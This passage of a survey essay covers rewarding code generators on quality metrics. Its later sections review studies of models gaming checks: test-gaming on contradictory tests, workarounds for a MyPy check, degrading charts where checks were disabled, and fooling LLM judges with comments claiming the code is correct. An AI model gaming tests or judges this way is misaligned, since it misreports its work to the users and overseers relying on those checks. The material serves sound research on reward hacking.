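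A larger experiment found no collapse. Ouyang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Study of Reinforcement Learning Reward for Code Generation*, trained four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters for up to 719 steps. When a Pylint score was the only reward, the share of problems solved in MBPP, a set of basic Python tasks, rose by 1.6 to 3.7 percentage points for all four models. On HumanEval+, one model lost 5.4 points, one gained 4.3 and the other two hardly changed. Pylint divides its penalties by the number of statements, so shortening a program does not automatically raise its score, and the reward also required parseable code. Ouyang and colleagues tested only correctness, so their results don't show whether the models' code became more or less readable.

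In the results that state a model's size, severe losses of correctness occurred only in models with 3 billion parameters or fewer. Whether they occurred also depended on the task and on how the reward treated length. Kadam's review of 628 studies of techniques for improving generated code is therefore too general in concluding that quality-only rewards make models collapse to degenerate output.

### What a correctness requirement removes

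The empty programs are a case of extremal Goodhart, specifically what Manheim and Garrabrant call a change of regime. Fewer findings may go with better code among programs that attempt a task, but not among programs that don't. Selecting outputs by metric score can also favor empty programs, since models such as DeepSeek-Coder sometimes return nothing, but training makes a model return them regularly.

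Requiring programs to pass tests removes the part of the extremal effect that comes from programs that don't do their job, including those that lack features the tests cover. It doesn't exclude strange programs that work, such as the version of `shipping_cost` that replaces conditions with multiplication. MyPy has a similar loophole, because Python's annotation `Any` stands for a value of any type. A function with `Any` in every position meets the annotation requirement but gives the reader no information about its types.

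The requirement's effect also depends on how the reward combines the two scores. With α at ½, REAL's formula gives ½ to an empty program that runs but passes no tests. A program that passes every test but lacks one annotation also gets ½, and one that passes half the tests and has a finding gets only ¼. The average gives clean, working code the highest reward, but it ranks some useless programs above partly working ones.

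*RLPF* (2026), which rewards fast code, uses a stricter rule. A failed program earns at most 0.10 and a correct one at least 0.15, so speed cannot compensate for a wrong answer. The same rule would work with a readability metric. Masud and colleagues similarly advise applying learned judgments only to code that already runs correctly.

The rule needs a clear line between right and wrong, which some tasks don't have. *Decomposer* (2026) describes a model that turns music files into programs, which can reproduce the music more or less closely. Without a readability reward, the model wrote long programs that transcribed the music almost note by note. As the weight on readability rose, the programs became more abstract and easier to edit but reproduced the music less faithfully.

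### Better scores, similar ratings

Robeyns and Aitchison provide the most favorable evidence for training on metrics. Their reward was

r = 0.2 r_format + 0.3 r_correct + 0.5 r_quality, with r_quality = 1/(1 + W)

where W is the weighted number of findings. The findings included excessive complexity, unused code, poor names and missing descriptions, as well as security and performance problems. They trained three small models on 200 Python problems, with and without the quality term. Human evaluators, who did not know which model had written what, preferred the code from the quality-trained version of Qwen2.5 3B in 78.6% of 159 comparisons. Its code was also shorter on average.

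So a reward built largely from analyzer findings can produce code that people like better. But the evaluators only had to pick the higher-quality snippet, and the model they preferred also passed more tests (69% against 57%), so some of the preference may have been for code that worked. The formula also left room for correctness to collapse, because a correctly formatted program with no findings that fails every test earns 0.7, while one that passes every test but has four low-severity findings earns 0.6. The two 3-billion-parameter models still kept or improved their correctness, but the smallest model, OLMo 2 with 1 billion parameters, gained 7 points in quality score and lost 9 in correctness.

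Kadam trained the two Gemma 4 models in the comparison of selection and feedback in three ways:

- imitation of programs that passed their tests and had no analyzer findings
- preference training on pairs of working programs, favoring the one with fewer findings
- reinforcement learning with GRPO, rewarding programs that passed their tests and had no findings

All the trained models then used the same best-of-four selection as the untrained ones, so differences between their results and the "best of four" rows below come from the training.

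| Model | Method | Issues per thousand lines | Cognitive complexity | Judge (1–5) | HumanEval+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | Single attempt | 26.5 | 9.8 | 3.74 | 96.1% |
| | Best of four | 19.2 | 8.9 | 4.48 | 94.0% |
| | Imitation | 16.7 | 8.5 | 4.54 | 87.4% |
| | Preference pairs | 15.1 | 8.7 | 4.51 | 85.5% |
| | Reinforcement learning | 12.9 | 8.4 | 4.51 | 88.3% |
| Gemma 4 26B | Single attempt | 28.9 | 9.7 | 3.96 | 89.2% |
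| | Best of four | 20.7 | 9.9 | 4.27 | 86.4% |
| | Imitation | 18.1 | 9.6 | 4.37 | 88.7% |
| | Preference pairs | 16.7 | 9.7 | 4.19 | 90.5% |
| | Reinforcement learning | 14.0 | 9.4 | 4.44 | 92.9% |

Training removed 2.50 to 6.69 more issues per thousand lines than best-of-four alone. The Opus judge's ratings moved by at most 0.17 points, and cognitive complexity changed by no more than the margin of error. Human ratings rose by 0.02 to 0.07 points, which is within the margin of error of about 0.26.

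On these two models, going from a single attempt to best-of-four raised the judge's rating by 0.07 points for each issue removed. Reinforcement learning then added only 0.015 points per issue. Causal Goodhart would produce this pattern, as it would in the analyzer loop. Diminishing returns would too, since the trained models started from code the judge already rated above 4. Unlike the loop, reinforcement learning did not lower the ratings, possibly because a trained model writes the whole program in its new style, which may leave fewer awkward repairs than patching a finished program.

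The optimization pressure in this experiment was moderate. Kadam adjusted only a small set of added weights and, because of REAL's early result, never trained on quality alone. The experiment therefore can't show where a collapse would begin.

The effect on correctness seems to differ between the two models. On the 26B model, the combined reward caused no collapse, and the HumanEval+ score was 3.7 points above that of a single attempt, a difference within the margin of error. On the 31B model, all three kinds of training left the score 7.72 to 10.59 points below that of a single attempt.

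There are good reasons to doubt that training on the metric caused that loss. The untrained 31B model's score on the same benchmark fell 11.1 points when it criticized and revised its own code without the analyzer. On programming contests held after the model's training data ended, the three trained versions solved between 27.3% and 28.1% of the problems, compared with 27.7% for a single attempt. Earlier exposure to the problems or a starting score near the maximum could explain the drop, as with the analyzer loop's losses on HumanEval+. However, a real loss of less than about six points on the contests could have gone undetected.

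### Rewards that favor longer code

Rewards based on people's preferences have tended to make output longer. Kadam cites 2023 work by Singhal and colleagues on training with human feedback, in which longer answers accounted for most of the gain in reward and a reward for length alone reproduced most of the improvements. That work did not study code quality, and it is weak evidence about current models. But an LLM judge that favors thorough-looking answers could have the same effect if it were used as a readability reward, and Kadam found no study of code that controls for this.

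GRPO can lengthen output for a separate reason. In its original form, the algorithm spreads each attempt's advantage evenly over its tokens, the word fragments a model writes one at a time. If the advantage is −1, each token in a failed 100-token program receives a push of −0.01, while each token in a failed 400-token program receives only −0.0025. Training therefore discourages long failures less than short ones. Robeyns and Aitchison used this form and still got shorter code, so the content of the reward can outweigh the bias.

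The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar case in a commercial coding agent, which was trained partly with rewards for coding style. During training, the model began to leave long chains of thought in code comments, and its developers note that they sometimes add rewards to correct such behavior. The training also penalized effort, including the number of thinking tokens, so the model may have moved its reasoning into comments because the penalty there was lower, though the report does not establish this.

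The two directions affect the metrics differently:

| Metric | Shorter code with parts left out | Longer code with more comments | Longer code with more checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | Better | Worse if the tool counts comments | Worse |
| Cyclomatic and cognitive complexity | Usually better | No change | Worse |
| Halstead volume | Better | No change | Worse |
| Radon's Maintainability Index | Usually better | Better, up to about 59% comments | Usually worse |
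| Number of analyzer findings | Usually fewer | Little change | Usually more |

A team that monitored only complexity would mistake missing features for an improvement and would not notice a large increase in comments. Radon's index would rise in both cases. To detect these changes, the team would have to track program length, the share of comments and test results separately during training.

### Missing evidence on comprehension

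No published experiment appears to have trained a model on a readability metric and then tested whether people understood its code better. Robeyns and Aitchison's evaluators and Kadam's raters judged code by looking at it. Of the 124 training studies in Kadam's review, only 15 measured any aspect of quality other than the one they targeted, and about a fifth used any human evaluation.

The closest evidence comes from *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026), which did not train models on metric scores but measured how well participants understood the JavaScript game they had just built with a coding agent. Participants whose code had fewer lines, a smaller share of comments and a lower Halstead volume understood it better. This suggests that a reward that leads models to pad code with comments could do more harm than one that leads them to shorten it, provided the shorter code still does the whole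 job. But the study did not assign program length at random, so participants who understood their game well may have asked the agent for less code.

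## Tests for deliberate gaming by code generators

A script that picks the least complex of a thousand functions has no goals, so it cannot cause adversarial Goodhart, however misleading its choice is. A language model trained on a score is harder to classify. Suppose a model passes a complexity limit by replacing the conditions in `shipping_cost` with multiplication. It could produce the same code because training rewarded branchless code, or because it is trying to pass the check and expects the tool to miss the problem.

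### When a generator counts as an adversary

On one view, a trained model merely follows its reward, so calling it an "adversary" adds nothing to the explanation. If a team rewards low complexity and gets low complexity, the team chose the wrong target, and the causal and extremal effects already explain the result. *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (Manheim, 2018) quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who describes such failures as "errors in specifying the objective, period".

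The other position is that the model is an agent whose goal is to pass the check, while the team's goal is understandable code. It doesn't matter that the team's own reward created this difference. Nor does the model need to mean harm, because Manheim's definition of a failure between agents does not require malice. The distinction matters when a team closes a loophole, because an agent with the goal of passing will look for another one, while a model that has only learned a habit will not adapt until somebody retrains it.

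The cobra effect fits a model that learned from its reward to pursue passing checks. But it can occur without deliberate gaming, since Manheim notes that a badly designed incentive may just produce the simpler, single-agent failures. Adversarial misalignment requires the agent to have a conflicting goal of its own and to use its knowledge of the team's selection rule to advance that goal, like the vendor whose generator promotes a paid library. Obscure code with a good score is not enough to establish adversarial misalignment, because a generator may write such code just to get the score.

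To find out whether a generator knows that its changes won't help a reader, an experimenter can vary who checks the code and keep the task the same. The simplest predictions are:

| Generator | No check | Complexity limit | Complexity limit, and an engineer reads the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has a habit of writing branchless code | Obscure | Obscure | Obscure |
| Believes that low complexity means readable | Usually ordinary | Obscure | Obscure |
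| Knows better but wants to pass | Ordinary | Obscure | Readable, or obscure in a less noticeable way |

Mentioning an engineer could also just remind the generator that readability matters. The instructions should therefore state the same requirement each time and change only who or what will check the code.

### Evidence that models respond to the checker

The Alignment Forum post *Why do models task game* describes an experiment close to this design. DeepSeek V4 Pro had to set up a check that ran the type checker MyPy on every source file in a Python project, then commit its work with the check passing. The project already contained 258 type errors. In 69 of 100 runs, the model did not fix them and typically used a workaround to get its commit through.

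The researchers then added a notice that a grader would review whether the check covered every file. The versions of the notice were almost identical except for the grader they named. The model gamed the task less when the grader was a senior engineer than when it was a simple pattern-matching script. With the script, the model often guessed which pattern it would match. A fixed habit doesn't explain this difference, and neither does a misunderstood requirement, since every notice repeated the requirement.

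In a second experiment, the same model had to make charts display faster without changing their appearance. In one run it met the time limit by degrading the charts, after noting that the automatic checks would not detect this. The researchers restarted that run many times from just before the decision. Telling the model that the missing check was working again eliminated the gaming, while telling it that the check was still disabled had little or no effect. Only 2 of 77 ordinary runs had shown this behavior, so the experiment shows that it can occur but not that it is common.

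Models' statements about their motives are weaker evidence. DeepSeek V4 Pro sometimes wrote sentences like "I want to pass" before cheating on a puzzle. When researchers compared continuations with and without such sentences, the sentences raised the cheating rate by only 5 percentage points, with an interval from −1 to 11. When the UK's AI Security Institute asked models about their attempted cheating on cybersecurity tests afterward, the models described it as wrong less than half the time. Claude Opus 4.7 produced no visible reasoning in 87% of its cheating cases in those tests, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*.

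Occasionally the reasoning is explicit. Phan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CheatBench*, describe a protein design task in which Claude Opus 5 wrote that it should not look at a colleague's work, then opened the file in its next step. Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, report a more confusing case in which a small model that had learned to cheat on tests could still recognize the tricks as cheating, but did not apply that knowledge to itself and described its own use of them as a way to prevent cheating.

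### Contradictory tests

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measures how often models put passing tests above following instructions. It alters the tests for existing programming tasks so that they contradict the written task. In the "one-off" sets, one test expects a wrong result, and in the "conflicting" sets, two tests contradict each other. The instructions tell models to follow the written task and to stop if they find faulty tests, so any model that passes has broken its instructions.

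GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the one-off tasks from SWE-bench, which consists of repairs to real software projects. It cheated on 54% of the conflicting SWE-bench tasks and 2.9% of the one-off contest problems from LiveCodeBench, so the 76% should not be read as a general rate of dishonesty.

Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues (2026), in *The Memory Trap*, ran newer models on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks:

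| Model | Cheating rate | With notes from earlier sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 28–30% | 4 points higher |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 28–30% | 16 points higher |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 28–30% | 19 points higher |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 29% | 74% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 18% | 19% |

The rates without notes may not be a real improvement on GPT-5's 54%, because the two studies set different limits on run length and Liang and colleagues counted runs that hit the limit as honest.

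The models wrote the notes themselves, from ten harmless maintenance sessions in which the tests really were out of date and needed updating. Opus 4.8 then cheated more than twice as often. This looks more like a misapplied procedure than a plan to deceive. A high cheating rate can thus come from a habit as well as from a conflicting goal.

The wording of the task also had a large effect. On the conflicting LiveCodeBench tasks, Zhong and colleagues lowered GPT-5's gaming rate from 92% to 1% by replacing a loose prompt with one that told it to stop and explain any flawed tests. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, giving GPT-5 the option to hand the problem to a person cut the rate from 54% to 9%. An agent determined to pass by any means would not have taken that option. The option helped much less with Claude Opus 4.1, so the result may not apply to other models.

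Phan and colleagues object that a model given contradictory tests can repair them openly, which a user might welcome. Their benchmark uses tasks that appear solvable and make clear that the user expects honest work. Nine agents from 2026 had overall cheating rates between 11% (Claude Opus 5.5) and 78% (Grok 4.7). In the software engineering category, three agents never cheated and one cheated on 68% of the tasks. Agents cheated no less often in runs where they suspected a test of their honesty.

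### Whether more optimization widens the gap

In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) had coding agents build 30 programs, from a small data parser to an operating system kernel. The agents could see tests of individual features, while hidden tests checked whether the features worked together, as the specification required. Nearly all agents scored close to the maximum on the visible tests, but their scores on the hidden tests varied widely.

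At the 90th percentile of runs, the gap widened by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in the length of the reference solution. That trend implies an increase of about 50 points from the smallest program (1,500 lines) to the largest (110,000). But a larger program is a harder task, which is not the same as more optimization pressure.

The number of search steps is a better measure of pressure. The gap did not disappear with more steps, and for some agents it widened late in the search. One search method always kept the version with the best visible score, which should widen the gap if selection causes it. This method produced the largest gap for the Codex agent, but for OpenCode a more elaborate search produced a larger one. Visible scores were already near the maximum, so the later steps had little left to optimize. The experiment shows that more search does not reliably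 close the gap, but it does not show that more search steadily widens it.

Zhao and colleagues go too far in calling the whole gap reward hacking, because honest mistakes also produce features that work separately and fail together. Stronger models had smaller gaps, as one would expect if much of the gap came from a lack of skill. Some programs did contain apparently deliberate exploits, but the size of the gap doesn't separate those from bugs.

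This may also explain the apparent conflict with Zhong and colleagues' finding that more capable models generally cheated more. Their tasks had no honest solution, so skill could only help a model find a dishonest one, whereas on ordinary tasks it also makes honest work easier.

### Superficial edits and LLM judges

An LLM judge reads comments and names as language, so a generator can use them to influence the judge without changing what the program does. *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover* (Moon, Hwang et al., 2025) tested this with 2,000 human-written programs in five languages, half of them correct. The researchers made superficial edits to comments and variable names, or added unused functions. They then asked six models whether each program was correct, and every model changed some of its verdicts.

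The largest fall in GPT-4o's accuracy, 26.7 points, occurred when comments misdescribed what correct Java programs were for. That shows how fragile the judge was, but the edit lowered its opinion of the code, so a generator seeking a high score would avoid it. Other edits would help such a generator:

- A comment declaring the code correct made GPT-4o accept 9 to 12 points more of the incorrect programs in C++, Python, Java and JavaScript. For Llama 3.1 70B, the increase was 20 to 25 points.
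- Random 24-letter variable names made judges more favorable in 80% of the cases tested, although people would find such names harder to read.
- Eight unused functions made Python programs more than five times as long. Gemini 2.0 Flash then accepted 53% of the incorrect ones, up from 37%.

Counting metrics are harder to influence in this way. Adding a comment to `shipping_cost` that says a senior engineer found the code clear and correct leaves its cyclomatic complexity at 5 and its cognitive complexity at 8. To lower those numbers, a generator has to change the structure of the code, even if the change doesn't help a reader. The comment alone may change a judge's score, and tests can't catch this because the program still works. The judge also has no published rule that a team could inspect for loopholes. *Bias in the Loop* (2026), an audit of judges in software engineering, also considers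 the risk that a judge may favor code from its own model family because the style is familiar.

Formulas are not always harder to fool than LLM judges. Radon's Maintainability Index rewards comments regardless of their content, and a judge can notice a pointless helper function that a complexity formula rewards. Moon and colleagues asked judges from 2024 and 2025 about correctness, not readability. In Wang and Barr's experiment, GPT-6.1 Sol lowered its readability score for nearly all the Java code with worsened names, so random names would probably not fool it, but the experiment did not test flattering comments.

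### Code that convinces people

Models can also be scored by human approval. In 2024, Wen and colleagues found that models trained on people's preferences wrote programs that were harder for people to evaluate. Hu and colleagues summarize the wider result by saying that the training made incorrect answers more convincing without improving correctness. If evaluators miss a fault, the program gets a higher reward than one with an obvious fault, so training can favor hidden faults even if the model never plans to hide them. An adversarial model would produce similar programs, but this result alone does not show that the model was deliberately gaming the evaluation.

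Wen and colleagues' study used models that are now outdated, but it bears more directly on comprehension than most later work on cheating, because people who can't tell whether a program works have probably not understood it. Hu and colleagues have since studied how cheating spreads between coding agents that read one another's programs. In one series of hard tasks, Gemini 3.1 Pro cheated more and more often after the model that had started the cheating was gone, and the justifications in its code became more frequent and more persuasive. This is only indirect evidence about human readers, since the readers in the study were agents.

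### Complexity, length and style metrics

Cheating on a test shows that a model can pursue a score against its instructions, but not that it would knowingly write obscure code to satisfy a readability metric. The contradictory tests left no honest way to pass, whereas a programmer can usually meet a complexity limit by reorganizing the code. A model under such a limit therefore has less reason to cheat, and its instructions may not forbid obscure code.

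The MyPy experiment comes closest to testing a style metric, and it contains evidence that the model knowingly manipulated the check. But the model evaded the check without changing the code, whereas gaming a complexity or length score would involve rewriting the code to look better than it is.

*LLM Agent-Assisted Reverse Engineering with Quantitative Readability Metrics* (2026), which uses readability metrics to guide an agent, calls its complexity score "difficult to game" because lowering complexity requires real refactoring. Chapados and colleagues' results contradict this, since the agents they tested improved their erosion scores mainly by splitting functions. But the agents had been told to split functions, so the result shows that the score is easy to shift, not that the agents knew the splits were useless.

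Kadam applies the word "gaming" both to fixes that satisfy an analyzer but not reviewers and to the trivial code that models produce when trained on quality alone. Both are failures of the metric that blind optimization can produce. A stronger test would give a model a complexity limit, then show it its own solution and a plainer version in a new session and ask which is easier to read. If the model regularly chose the plainer version but kept submitting obscure code except when it expected an engineer to read it, that would be a good reason to call the model an adversary of the metric.
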